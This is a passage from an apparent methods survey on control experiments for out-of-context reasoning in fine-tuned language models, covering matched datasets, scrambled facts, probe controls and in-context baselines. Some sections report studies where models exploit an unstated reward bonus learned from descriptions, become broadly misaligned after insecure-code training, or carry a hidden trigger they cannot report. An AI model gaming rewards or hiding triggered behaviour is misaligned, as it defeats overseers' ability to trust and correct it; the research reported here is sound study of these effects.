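Berglund and colleagues did use a missing-premise control in another version of the chatbot experiment, which tested whether descriptions could help a model find a loophole in its training. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on descriptions of ten chatbots, with worked demonstrations for two of them. They trained the control model on the same data but removed the 300 descriptions of Pangolin, just under a tenth of the documents, without replacing them.

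They then trained both models by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's replies and makes the kinds that score highly more common. The prompts, written in English, asked for the one-sentence review Pangolin would give a film. A reply earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 more if it was in German, a language no prompt mentioned.

The researchers fine-tuned each version five times and ran reinforcement learning ten times from each result, giving 50 runs with the Pangolin descriptions and 50 without. With the descriptions, the models learned to reply in German 88% of the time within 500 steps, and their average reward reached 9.16. The control models never discovered the bonus. They learned to write increasingly positive reviews and ended with an average reward of 0.95, much like LLaMA models that had skipped the first round of fine-tuning.

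This is good evidence that the Pangolin descriptions mattered. Neither reinforcement learning nor fine-tuning on other chatbots was enough for the models to find the bonus, and a difference this large over 50 runs is unlikely to be luck. But the prompt named Pangolin, so the models needed only one premise, and the experiment did not test two-hop reasoning.

The gap between 9.16 and 0.95 also doesn't measure how strongly the descriptions affected the model before reinforcement learning. Training can reinforce German only if the model sometimes produces it, but a few German replies may be enough because the bonus is ten times the maximum sentiment reward. In the earlier test without rewards, which used a different prompt, LLaMA-7B replied in German to 9% of Pangolin's questions. The starting rate here could have been even lower. The documents in this version described Narwhal as a Spanish speaker,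 yet only 0.01% of the model's replies as Narwhal were in Spanish when reinforcement learning began.

The control model was also trained on 300 fewer documents about German. If those documents made the other model slightly more likely to use German whatever the chatbot, that model could have found the bonus without connecting German with Pangolin. Berglund and colleagues found that, as reinforcement learning went on, German also became more common in replies as Narwhal and as Barracuda, a French speaker, but the increase was at least an order of magnitude smaller than for Pangolin. This is only weak evidence that the model linked German to Pangolin before reinforcement learning, because all the rewarded prompts named Pangolin and reinforcement learning could have created the link by itself. Comparing the chatbots' use of German just before reinforcement learning and adding a control that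 scrambles which chatbot speaks which language would both be more informative.

### When the control differs in other ways

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested the reverse inference, from a chatbot's behaviour to its name. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on descriptions of three chatbots: Pangolin, Axolotl (which uses words beginning with vowels) and a version of Albatross that gives wrong yes-or-no answers. Their control models were not fine-tuned on any descriptions.

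In one test, they put a few German replies into the conversation as if the model had written them, then asked the model its name. GPT-4o trained on the descriptions called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, while the control could not identify itself as any of the chatbots. But the trained model also called itself Pangolin 49% of the time when the conversation contained no German. Fine-tuning had made it much more likely to use that name regardless of the conversation, so the German replies account for only about 35 of the 84 percentage points. The same tests with Axolotl and Albatross, and all the tests with GPT-4o-mini, did not support the inference.

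In the other test, the researchers trained all the models on replies with a rising share of words that begin with vowels. GPT-4o trained on the descriptions took four rounds to reach half, while the control took seven. GPT-4o-mini showed no significant difference. Imran and colleagues note that the descriptions were all of similar length and biased the models trained on them towards short replies, with unknown effects on the results. A control trained on equally short descriptions of other chatbots would have had the same bias.

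Even a missing-premise control would leave another explanation open. *Cross-context abduction*, a forum post about the same experiments, suggests that repeatedly training a model on "Pangolin" and "German" together may bring the two closer inside the model without any reasoning.

An informal follow-up to the chatbot experiment used a better-matched baseline. Its author added six less familiar tasks, with 300 descriptions for each. For example, the chatbot Lizard gives the month of a holiday, Fox gives a number much larger than the one in the prompt, and Hedgehog predicts a high price for Ethereum and a large fall for Bitcoin. The baseline was the score of a model trained on the earlier chatbot data but not on the new descriptions. After training on the new descriptions, a smaller GPT-3 model did no better than the baseline, while a larger one beat it on the Lizard and Fox tasks, probably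 the easiest of the six.

The larger model also seemed to succeed on Hedgehog, but the researcher read its replies and judged the result spurious. A missing-premise control can't catch every error of this kind. If the descriptions teach a model to reply with a bare number, the grader may accept some of its numbers by accident. The control model won't have learned to reply that way, so comparing the two models may not reveal the error.

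On the original tasks, the model often named the task before doing it, writing "calling code" before the code itself, and the grader had wrongly counted this as answering without written reasoning. Under a stricter rule, the average score fell from 34% to 17%. Adding examples of the desired format to the prompt brought it back to about the old level.

### Matched datasets in studies of broad changes

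Matched controls are especially important when researchers claim that narrow training has changed a model's behaviour everywhere. The best-known such claim is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They also trained two control models, one on secure code and one on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose, such as a computer security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. The two insecure-code datasets differed in the reason for writing the code, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect.

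Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the comparison on GPT-4o and 12 open models. Training on secure code also made answers somewhat worse, so they measured emergent misalignment as the gap between a model trained on insecure code and the same model trained on secure code. They had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and a second model graded the completions from 0 to 10. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models showed a significant gap in both training runs. The gap was about 1 point for Qwen3-235B and 3 to 4 points for DeepSeek-V3.1.

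Their results also show why the two models should train for the same number of steps. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had acquired 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, but the gap was still near zero and only later grew sharply. If one model had trained longer than the other, the difference between them would partly reflect the extra steps.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) matched the training prompts as well. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they built a control with the same prompts but harmless replies, then trained models on both versions with the same settings and random seed. Across eight open models, training on the control data hardly changed the model's behavior, so the training prompts and the test questions can't account for the misalignment.

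Using the same seed does not fully rule out training randomness as a cause of the differences, although Domingues and colleagues argue that it does. A seed can fix the starting values and the order of the data, but the size of an effect may still depend on the choice of seed. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, Llama-3.1-70B showed a significant gap with one seed but not with the other.

### Two sets of sports teams

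*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* shows how a matched dataset can overturn a conclusion. The experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on two datasets, one with 98 examples and one with 99. Every example asked for the model's favourite sports team. The answers were teams from coastal American states in one set and teams from the South in the other. The hypothesis was that the coastal model would become more liberal and the southern model more conservative.

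Both fine-tuned models then rated their agreement with nine political questions from 0 to 9. The original model had put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine. After fine-tuning, the answers spread out and sometimes changed a lot. The original model gave support for the US immigration agency ICE a 5, while both fine-tuned models often gave it a 0. Both also gave gun rights higher ratings than the original did, and both occasionally gave gay marriage a 1, where the original had answered 9 with near certainty.

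The southern and coastal models gave similar answers to most questions, and neither leaned clearly to one side, so whatever moved the answers was mostly common to both datasets. Without the coastal model, the southern model's support for gun rights and occasional opposition to gay marriage would have looked like confirmation.

The paper suggests two possible causes of the spread. All the training examples show the model stating a preference, while the original model usually denies having opinions, so fine-tuning may have taught it to express opinions of any kind. The models also became less coherent, so some of the spread may be noise. A third model, trained to name a favourite fruit, would help to show whether training on sport mattered. With only one model trained on each set of teams, small differences between the models are hard to interpret.

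### When fine-tuning adds one vector

A general shift can have a very simple form inside the model. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to choose either the risky or the safe option in scenarios where the risky option was not labelled. The model could then describe its own attitude to risk, as if it had inferred this from its choices.

The researchers restricted the fine-tuning to one layer of the network and recorded what it added to the activations at 40 positions, half in a training example and half in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the additions lay along the same line, so fine-tuning was adding roughly the same vector at each position, at varying strengths. When the researchers trained a single vector directly and left the rest of the model unchanged, it worked at least as well as fine-tuning. The words most closely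 aligned with the vectors from the safe models included "cautious" and "lowering".

This suggests a less impressive explanation for the model's self-description. A vector that pushes the model towards risk in general will affect both its choices and how it describes itself, without the model drawing any conclusion from those choices.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the untrained model shows that the answers changed, but not why. Suppose that training on these scenarios adds a vector *u* whatever the choices are, perhaps one that favours short answers, and that training on risky choices adds a further vector *w*. The comparison with the untrained model measures the combined effect of *u* and *w*. A matched model trained on the same scenarios with randomly chosen options would also acquire *u*, so comparing the two trained models isolates the effect of *w*, as long as the two effects add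 up.

The matched comparison doesn't show whether *w* is tied to the premise or applies to every prompt. To find out, researchers can ask both models about something unrelated. In the chatbot experiment, they could count German replies under Pangolin's name and under Narwhal's, with and without the Pangolin descriptions. If the descriptions raise both counts equally, the model has only become more likely to reply in German, whatever the name. If they raise Pangolin's count much more, the effect depends on the name.

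One vector can also reproduce results that are not general shifts. For the tasks about hidden cities and functions, the researchers added their directly trained vectors only at the code name, such as "City 12345". Such a vector has no effect on a prompt without the code name, so it is closer to a stored meaning for that name than to a general shift. Even a vector always added at the last word of the prompt could produce different behaviour on different prompts. The researchers trained one to make the model choose risky options only when a trigger phrase appeared, and it worked almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. But neither this model nor one with ordinary fine-tuning could report that it had a trigger, so this test doesn't show whether some out-of-context reasoning needs more than a vector.

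Mixing ordinary text into the training data can reduce a general shift. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that this removed most of the bias on unrelated text. Berglund and colleagues had tried a similar mixture to make their fine-tuning more like a model's original training. Even when web text made up 80% of the data, the chatbot score fell only modestly. A general shift may therefore explain only a small part of that score, though nobody measured the shift in those models directly.

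### Training only the new names

Researchers can also limit what fine-tuning changes. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, added invented symbols to the vocabularies of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and trained only the embeddings of those symbols, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. Because all other weights stayed fixed, the model behaves exactly as it did before on any prompt without a new symbol, so this training cannot make it refuse less or guess more on other questions.

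The symbols stood for items in relations such as "smaller than". The models learned that *a* is smaller than *b* and that *b* is smaller than *c*, and had to judge whether *a* is smaller than *c*. After training only on true statements, Llama answered 97–99% of such questions correctly, but only 1% when the statement was reversed and therefore false. The learned embeddings apparently made the model treat every statement as true, a general shift confined to prompts with the new symbols.

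When the training data also included false statements, Llama's accuracy averaged 65% across all tests, compared with 49% for guessing in the same proportions as the training answers. The model did best on items far apart in the order, although comparing these should take more reasoning steps. The published version, *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, concludes from the structure of the learned embeddings that most of the reasoning happens during training, before anyone asks the question.

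## What happens when the training facts are scrambled?

A scrambled-facts control keeps every name, answer and sentence pattern in the training text and changes only which name goes with which answer, whereas removing or replacing a premise also changes the rest of the text. Researchers then fine-tune a second model on the scrambled documents, from the same starting point and for the same number of steps as the first.

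### Six people and three cities

Suppose a model is trained on documents that state where six invented people live, with 30 wordings for each person, and is then tested on which language each person speaks. No document mentions a language, so the model must already have learned, for example, that people in Paris speak French.

| Person | Original city | Conclusion | Scrambled city | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
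| Ana | Paris | French | Berlin | German |
| Ben | Paris | French | Tokyo | Japanese |
| Cleo | Berlin | German | Tokyo | Japanese |
| Dov | Berlin | German | Paris | French |
| Eve | Tokyo | Japanese | Paris | French |
| Finn | Tokyo | Japanese | Berlin | German |

Both models train on 30 documents about each person and 60 about each city, with the same sentences and the same total length. If this training makes a model refuse less often or more inclined to say "French", it should affect both models. They differ only in the link between person and city, which is what the conclusion depends on.

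Because the people are invented, the scrambled facts are false only in that they disagree with the original answers. Researchers can mark both models against both answer keys. A model that reasons perfectly from the scrambled documents gets 0% on the original key and 100% on the scrambled one, while a model that always answers "French" gets 33% on both. With real people, a model that answered from its earlier training instead of the documents would keep a high score on the original key.

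A purely random shuffle would work less well than the one in the table, where nobody keeps their city. Two of the six slots are in Paris, so Ana would stay there a third of the time, and on average two of the six people would keep their original city. A perfect reasoner would then average 33% on the original key, the same as the model that always outputs "French".

### Three ways to scramble

Each false link in the table is the same in every document. All 30 wordings put Ana in Berlin, so a model that reasons should conclude that she speaks German. The result would be convincing if this model scored about as high on the scrambled key as the first model did on the original key. A low score on the original key would not be enough, since scrambling might have confused the model. In the chatbot experiment, researchers could swap the tasks in the same way, so that Pangolin gives calling codes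 and Aardvark answers in German. A model that only repeats Quokka's sentence would score the same on either key.

Researchers can also let the links change between documents, so that ten of the statements about Ana place her in each city. The model then has no stable fact to learn, and reasoning should do no better than guessing. Any score above chance comes from something other than the links. However, contradictory documents may teach the model to disregard documents of that kind, which the original training would not do.

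When the training data include examples of the test question, as in the spouse experiment, a third option is to leave the premises alone and give those examples random answers. If the model had learned to answer only by copying a pattern in the examples, it should now fail on new people. If it was using knowledge it had before fine-tuning, it could still succeed, though the random answers might also teach it to ignore the premises.

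| Version | If the model reasons from the facts | If it has only learned which words go together | If it guesses or has shifted in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent false links | Follows them to the false conclusion | Follows them too | Same score on both keys |
| Links that change between documents | Falls to guessing | Falls to guessing | Score stays the same |
| Random answers to example questions | May still succeed on new people | Falls to guessing on new people | Score stays the same |

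The first row shows the method's main weakness. A model that associates Ana with Berlin and Berlin with German will reach "German" without reasoning. Changing who lives where can't reveal this, so researchers also have to scramble the rule by teaching the model that people in Paris speak a language other than French.

### Why probes needed a control

The idea comes from research on probes, small models that researchers train to read a property from the internal states of a larger one. A probe might learn to tell whether a word is a noun or a verb. Its success would not prove that the larger model represents grammar, because the probe also learned from labelled examples. A flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any labelling of the words, as long as the internal states distinguish one word from another.

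Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's success could come from this. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 grammatical tags at random, drawn in proportion to how common the real tags are. A word keeps its random tag in every sentence, so a probe can predict the tag only by recognizing the word and memorizing the answer. They then defined

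selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and compared several probes on ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted the real tags almost equally well, but the large probe could learn random tags nearly as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may simply reflect that words are easier to identify from that layer.

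When the value is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe used the relevant structure or something else, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), so a low value does not mean that the property is absent. The value also depends on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested probes that predict which word each word in a sentence attaches to. Their control assigned each word one of only three rules, such as always attaching to the first word, and one probe scored higher on this control than on real grammar.

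A difference between two accuracies also doesn't show how many errors remain. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) retrained its probes ten times on randomly permuted answers and averaged the results. For numerical predictions, it divided the error on the real task by the error on the control and subtracted the result from 1. Applied to the table above, this formula gives 90% for the linear probe and 63% for the large one. The large probe looks better by this measure than its selectivity of 4.5 suggests, because its control accuracy left little room for improvement.

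Control tasks rest on the assumption that the larger model holds no information about the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its method, which reads grammatical tags by prompting a language model, reached 74% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe compared, although the paper's other tests were more favorable to the method. A random tag is a fixed function of the word, and a language model certainly represents which word it is reading, so it does hold information that could help predict the tag.

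What a shuffled control can rule out depends on which labels are shuffled. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would work when transplanted, a procedure called patching. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gave every state at a given position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate there but removes any other link between states and labels. Probes were scored on how well they ranked successes above failures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

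Experiments on facts can't copy Hewitt and Liang's control directly. Most words in their test also occurred in the probe's training data, so the probe could memorize the words' random labels. In the spouse experiment, the tested two-hop questions are new, so if their answers were random, every model would score at chance and we would learn nothing from the control. The useful control randomizes something from training that recurs in the test, such as which language goes with which city.

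### Definitions that contradict the questions

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, put true and false links into the training data of a single model. They took 4,000 famous people, replaced most of their names with random strings, and fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on questions and answers about these aliases. For example, a question might ask what "xyz" did, with "queen" as the answer. Separate documents, which the paper calls definitions, linked an alias to a name, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra.

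Only half of these definitions were consistent with the questions and answers. An inconsistent one might identify an alias as Socrates when the answers described someone who lived in the United Kingdom. Each definition began with one of two random six-character tags, one for consistent definitions and the other for inconsistent ones, so the model could learn which definitions to rely on.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with no questions. This time every definition was correct, and only the tags differed.

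| Stage | People | Definitions in training | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Consistent, reliable tag | Yes |
| 1 | 1,000 | Inconsistent, unreliable tag | Yes |
| 1 | 400 | None | Yes |
| 1 | 400 | None, real names kept | Yes |
| 2 | 320 | Correct, reliable tag | No |
| 2 | 320 | Correct, unreliable tag | No |
| 2 | 320 | Correct, new tag | No |
| Neither | 240 | None | No |

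For each person in the first stage, five of the six questions were used for training and the sixth for testing. The model did best on the test question when it had a consistent definition, worse with no definition, and slightly worse still with an inconsistent one. A scrambled-facts control is meant to detect this last effect. The false definitions shifted some answers toward the wrong person, even though five training questions about the same alias contradicted them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think this probably happened just because the alias and the name appeared together.

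Their main claim rests on the second stage, in which the model answered questions about new aliases better when the definitions carried the reliable tag than the unreliable one. All these definitions were correct, and the model fitted both kinds equally well in training, so the difference must come from what it had learned about the tags. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with new aliases and tags, and describe the differences as small but significant. They call the effect implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second. An earlier workshop version, *Out-of-Context Meta-Learning in Large Language Models* (Krasheninnikov, 2023), called it out-of-context meta-learning.

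The results for the new tag complicate the claim that the model had learned to rely on the reliable source. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions under the new tag than with those under the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this. It would fit a model that had mostly learned to discount definitions under the unreliable tag and had come to rely somewhat less on those under either tag. However, when the researchers trained on all the data in one stage, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

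They also varied how well the tags predicted consistency. When each tag was right half the time, the model relied only on whether a definition fitted the questions. When the tags were right 95% of the time, it took up false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. So a model can follow a false link even when other training documents give it reason not to, if the link seems to come from a good source. When links change between documents, the contradictions can change how a model treats a whole class of documents, and its score may fall below what it would get by guessing.

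In a small follow-up on whether the models understood the definitions, the researchers fine-tuned a model on definitions alone and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". When asked who an alias was, the model used the "is" statements more than the "is not" statements. It showed no such preference on questions about attributes, such as the country where the person lived. We would expect this if the attribute answers came from the name and alias appearing together, since they do so in both "xyz is Cleopatra" and "xyz is not Cleopatra". Negation is a harder test than moving names around because it reverses the conclusion while keeping nearly every word.

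A further experiment shows that a model can score highly even when the definitions have no effect. The aliases stood for numbers, and a model trained from scratch had to say whether an alias's number appeared in a list. Consistent definitions helped when there were 12 training questions per alias. With more questions, accuracy easily reached 99%, but the definitions no longer made any difference, presumably because the model could already learn the numbers from the questions.

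### Someone else's definition

Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a related control in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, with the text in the prompt. They gave language models the definition of something that had appeared after the models were trained, such as the television series *Dracula*, and had them complete sentences about it. One of the 170 sentences was "Dracula makes me feel", with "scared" as the correct choice among several.

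GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, chose correctly 34% of the time before fine-tuning on the definition and 58% after. It scored 60% with the right definition in the prompt, but 28% with the definition of a randomly chosen other entity. The other entity's definition did not help, so the improvement came from what the right definition stated.

Onoe and colleagues used the same control on another dataset, made of Wikipedia sentences whose missing words appeared in the definition. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the missing words a higher probability. The right definition lowered the perplexity of T5, another older model, from 14.3 to 13.6. A random definition also lowered it to 13.6, so the gain can't be credited to the facts.

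Onoe and colleagues didn't fine-tune a model on a random definition and then ask about the original entity, but their check for side effects comes fairly close. After fine-tuning GPT-Neo on one entity, they tested it on sentences about similar entities, and its accuracy fell from 34% to 18%. Accuracy after fine-tuning on the right definition is 39 points above that 18% baseline, compared with 24 points above the model before fine-tuning. The 39-point figure may overstate the benefit, because a model that has just learned that *Dracula* is frightening may apply that to another series, and its mistakes there would lower the baseline.

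### Teaching the wrong language for each city

Huang and colleagues tested whether models extend a pairing from a fifth of the invented people to the rest, and they also scrambled the rule itself. Each dataset had 100 people split across five pairings, so four people demonstrated each pairing and 16 tested it.

The counterfactual version of the language dataset keeps the same cities and languages but reorders the languages so that every pairing is wrong. In it, Parisians speak Mandarin, people in Beijing speak German, and Berliners speak French. The other datasets pair things with no causal connection, such as professions with colours that people dislike.

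The table gives the average rank of the expected answer, where 0 is best. A model that can identify only the right type of answer averages 2, and a random order of all ten candidates averages 4.5.

| Model | City, real language | City, wrong language | Country, programming language | Profession, disliked colour | Sport, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
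| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The first two columns differ only in which language goes with which city. If the models had learned only from the four examples of each pairing, the columns would be about equal. For Gemma they nearly are, so a few examples were enough to make it predict that a new Parisian speaks Mandarin. The other four models did much worse with the wrong languages, probably because knowledge from their original training helped with the real pairings and interfered with the wrong ones.

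Qwen and Mistral showed no sign of having learned the wrong languages. A model that still associated Parisians with French would rank Mandarin anywhere from second to fifth, with an average rank of 2.5 if the remaining languages were in random order. Mistral's 2.10 could therefore mean either that it was confused or that it retained the correct languages. Scoring the answers against the real languages as well would distinguish the two.

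Each figure comes from only three runs, and Qwen's 4.55 has a standard error of 2.33. Huang and colleagues also tried six learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and reported the one with the best test result for each model and dataset. Choosing the rate this way favours success, so the table shows what the models can learn under good conditions more than what they usually learn. It also makes the failures on wrong languages more striking, because they occurred even at the best of the six rates.

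The researchers then repeated the test with 500 real people from PopQA, a collection of factual questions. They randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports and gave the sport for half of the people. A random order of the sports would average 4.5. Gemma's average was 0.68, OLMo's and Mistral's were about 1.4, and Qwen's was 3.30. Llama's was 2.29, but its standard error was 4.26, so that figure means very little. So the effect isn't limited to invented names, although it is noisier with real people.

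### A one-layer model that learns any pairing

Huang and colleagues explain these results with a much simpler model that has a single attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information from different words. The model scores an answer by adding two weights, one between the answer and the person and one between the answer and the relation, such as "speaks". If a person appears in training only with a city, no document shows which language should get the larger weight for that person.

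The model's behavior then depends on how its weights are stored. If they form a single matrix, training tends toward the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. That solution gives every language the same weight for a new person, so the model can only guess. Real transformers store this part of the network as a product of two matrices, and training then tends toward the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. This norm is low when the matrix's rows resemble one another.

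A grid of four weights illustrates the difference. Ana and Ben both live in Paris, but the training data state only Ana's language.

| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | *x* |

The sum of squares is 3 + *x*², which is smallest when *x* is 0, meaning Ben has no link to French. For *x* up to 1, the nuclear norm is √(4 + (1 − *x*)²), which is smallest when *x* is 1. Ben's row then matches Ana's, so the model predicts that he speaks French.

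For the full problem, Huang and colleagues prove that the product form ranks the right answer first for new people. Write *m*₁ for the number of people per city whose language is in the training data, and *m*₂ for the number whose language is not. In the solution that training tends toward, the right answer's score exceeds every other by at least

min(√(*m*₁ / *m*₂), 1)

on a scale where the lead for trained answers is at least 1. With four people and 16, as in the language datasets, this is 0.5. The lead depends on the ratio and not on the total, and a single example per city is enough to make it positive, which may explain why large models learn pairings from so few people. The theorem covers only the one-layer model, with its attention held fixed, so it makes no numerical prediction for Gemma or Llama. In a simulation with 80 people and 20 pairings, where one person in four demonstrated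 each pairing, both forms fitted the training data perfectly but only the product form extended the pairings to the others.

The proof doesn't depend on whether a pairing is true. If French and Mandarin are swapped throughout the data, the model learns the swapped pairing equally well, by the same argument. The difference between real and wrong languages in large models must therefore come from something the simple model lacks, most obviously knowledge from earlier training.

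### When is it deduction?

Huang and colleagues note that, according to earlier theory, a transformer needs at least two attention layers for multi-hop reasoning. Their one-layer model still passes the test, through what they call a shortcut. A model that extends a pairing to new people may therefore not have chained any facts together, even if it beats every guessing baseline and fails when its training data omit where people live.

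Generalizing from four Parisians to a fifth is induction from examples. It may be sensible, but its conclusion can be wrong even when every premise is right. A claim of deduction means that the model applied a rule to a case, which it should do reliably. Shaki and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested models on relations such as "smaller than". The models mostly beat chance by a statistically significant margin, and asking a question in several wordings made the right answer recoverable, but they conclude that the models did not reason consistently on every query.

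Researchers could get closer to testing deduction by leaving out the examples. In the six-person design, no document mentions a language, so the model can't learn which language goes with which city during fine-tuning. If it links Ana to Berlin and answers "German", it has combined a new fact with something it already knew. That knowledge may be little more than an association between Berlin and German, but the model has applied it to someone it had never seen paired with a language.

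## How well does the model do with the facts in the prompt?

A model fine-tuned on documents in which Ana lives in Paris may still fail to answer "French" when asked what language she speaks. It may be unable to retrieve the city from its weights or to use it for the next step, or it may not know which language Parisians speak. To narrow down the cause, researchers can put the sentence "Ana lives in Paris" in the prompt and ask again. If the model now answers correctly, it can do the task, and its earlier failure came from the way it retrieves or uses stored facts. If it still fails, the task is too hard for it or the question is unclear, and researchers can conclude little about its memory from the low score after fine-tuning.

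The in-context reference is the model's score when the prompt contains the premises, with the same questions, grading and ban on chain of thought. Researchers often treat it as an upper bound because reading a fact seems easier than remembering it. This assumption usually holds when the conclusion follows from two or three stated facts, but it can fail when the model has to work out a pattern from many examples.

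A high reference score doesn't show whether the model failed to retrieve the facts or failed to use them. Asking the model about each premise directly doesn't fully settle this, because a model may recall a fact and still be unable to use it, as in Shi's experiment.

### Making the two tests comparable

In the spouse experiment, the fine-tuned models learned 1,386 facts, two for each of the 693 triplets. To say where Russ's spouse was born, they had to find the right two. If the prompt contained only those two facts, "Showing" would be the only city in it, and a model could get full marks by copying it.

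| What to match | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Number of facts | The model searches two sentences in one test and a thousand facts in the other |
| Distractors | Without other people and cities in the prompt, the model can answer by copying |
| Order | If the two premises always stand next to each other or at the end, their position gives them away |
| Wording | "Answer in German" is an instruction, while "Pangolin answers in German" is a description that the model has to apply |
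| Reasoning aloud | A model that writes "Hay" before it answers has only one step left |

An exact match is often impossible, because a prompt holds less text than a training set and models get worse at finding facts in long prompts. In that case, it helps to run the reference twice, once with only the premises and once with as many other facts as will fit. The drop in score estimates how much harder the task becomes when the model has to search for the premises.

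Most researchers measure the reference score on the original model. But fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, which would lower the score from memory without changing the reference score. Researchers can avoid this mismatch by giving the premises to the missing-premise control, a model fine-tuned on facts about other people.

If the prompt contained real facts, a model might ignore it and answer from memory, so the reference would partly test memory too. Detkov and colleagues avoided this by using invented names in the prompt, but as a result the two tests differ in wording.

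### The recovered share

Write *W* for the score from knowledge in the weights, *C* for the score with the facts in the prompt and *F* for the floor, the score a model would get without the facts. Then

recovered share = (*W* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*)

If *W* is 25%, *C* is 85% and *F* is 5%, fine-tuning adds 20 points to the floor and the prompt adds 80, so the recovered share is 25%. This doesn't mean that the model has stored only a quarter of the facts, because it could have stored all of them and be able to use them only for some kinds of question.

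The formula works badly when *C* is close to *F*, and worse when it is lower.

| *W* | *C* | *F* | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85% | 5% | 25% |
| 6% | 7% | 5% | 50% |
| 8% | 7% | 5% | 150% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | Undefined |
| 10% | 3% | 5% | −250% |
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 200% |

In the second row, a model that gained one point seems to have recovered half of the ability. The model in the last row scores below the floor in both tests, yet its share is 200%, because dividing one negative number by another gives a positive one.

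Measurement error causes trouble well before *C* reaches *F*. If the three scores have independent standard errors *s*_W, *s*_C and *s*_F, and *R* is the recovered share, its own standard error is roughly

√(*s*_W² + *R*² *s*_C² + (1 − *R*)² *s*_F²) / (*C* − *F*)

If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the 25% share in the first row has a standard error of about 3 points. If *C* were 10% and *W* were 6.25%, the share would still be 25%, but its standard error would be about 50 points. Researchers should therefore report all three scores, and include the share only if *C* is clearly above *F*.

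The formula also assumes that both tests have the same floor. In the results from Onoe and colleagues, GPT-Neo scored 58% after fine-tuning and 60% with the right definition in the prompt. With its original 34% as the floor, fine-tuning recovered 24 of the 26 points gained from the prompt, or 92%. But the right floor for *C* is arguably the 28% that GPT-Neo scored with another entity's definition in the prompt, which raises the gain from the prompt to 32 points and lowers the share to 75%. If the floor for *W* is instead the 18% that fine-tuned models scored on sentences about similar entities, the share rises above 120%.

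### Do larger models remember better or just follow instructions better?

Larger models did better in the chatbot experiment. With the main prompt, the four GPT-3 models that Berglund and colleagues tested scored 10%, 14%, 29% and 37%, from smallest to largest. But larger models are also better at giving antonyms and calling codes when the prompt tells them to, so at least part of the improvement could be unrelated to reasoning from training data.

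To check this, the researchers put a description of the task, such as an instruction to answer in German, before the test question in the prompt. The models had not learned to follow instructions, so each prompt began with the same worked examples of unrelated tasks. The smaller models did worse here too. All the models did better with the instruction than from memory, and the gap was wider for the largest model (175 billion parameters) than for the one with 6.7 billion. The score from memory rose by 8 points between these two models, so the score with the instruction must have risen by more.

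The gap between a model's score with the instruction and its score from memory can widen while the ratio between them stays the same. Suppose a small model scores 20% from memory and 40% with the instruction, a large one scores 35% and 70%, and the floor is zero. The gap grows from 20 to 35 points, but both models score half as much from memory as with the instruction. The large model's whole improvement from memory could then come from being better at the tasks. Berglund and colleagues found no consistent ratio between the two scores and thought larger models and less noisy experiments would help clarify the trend.

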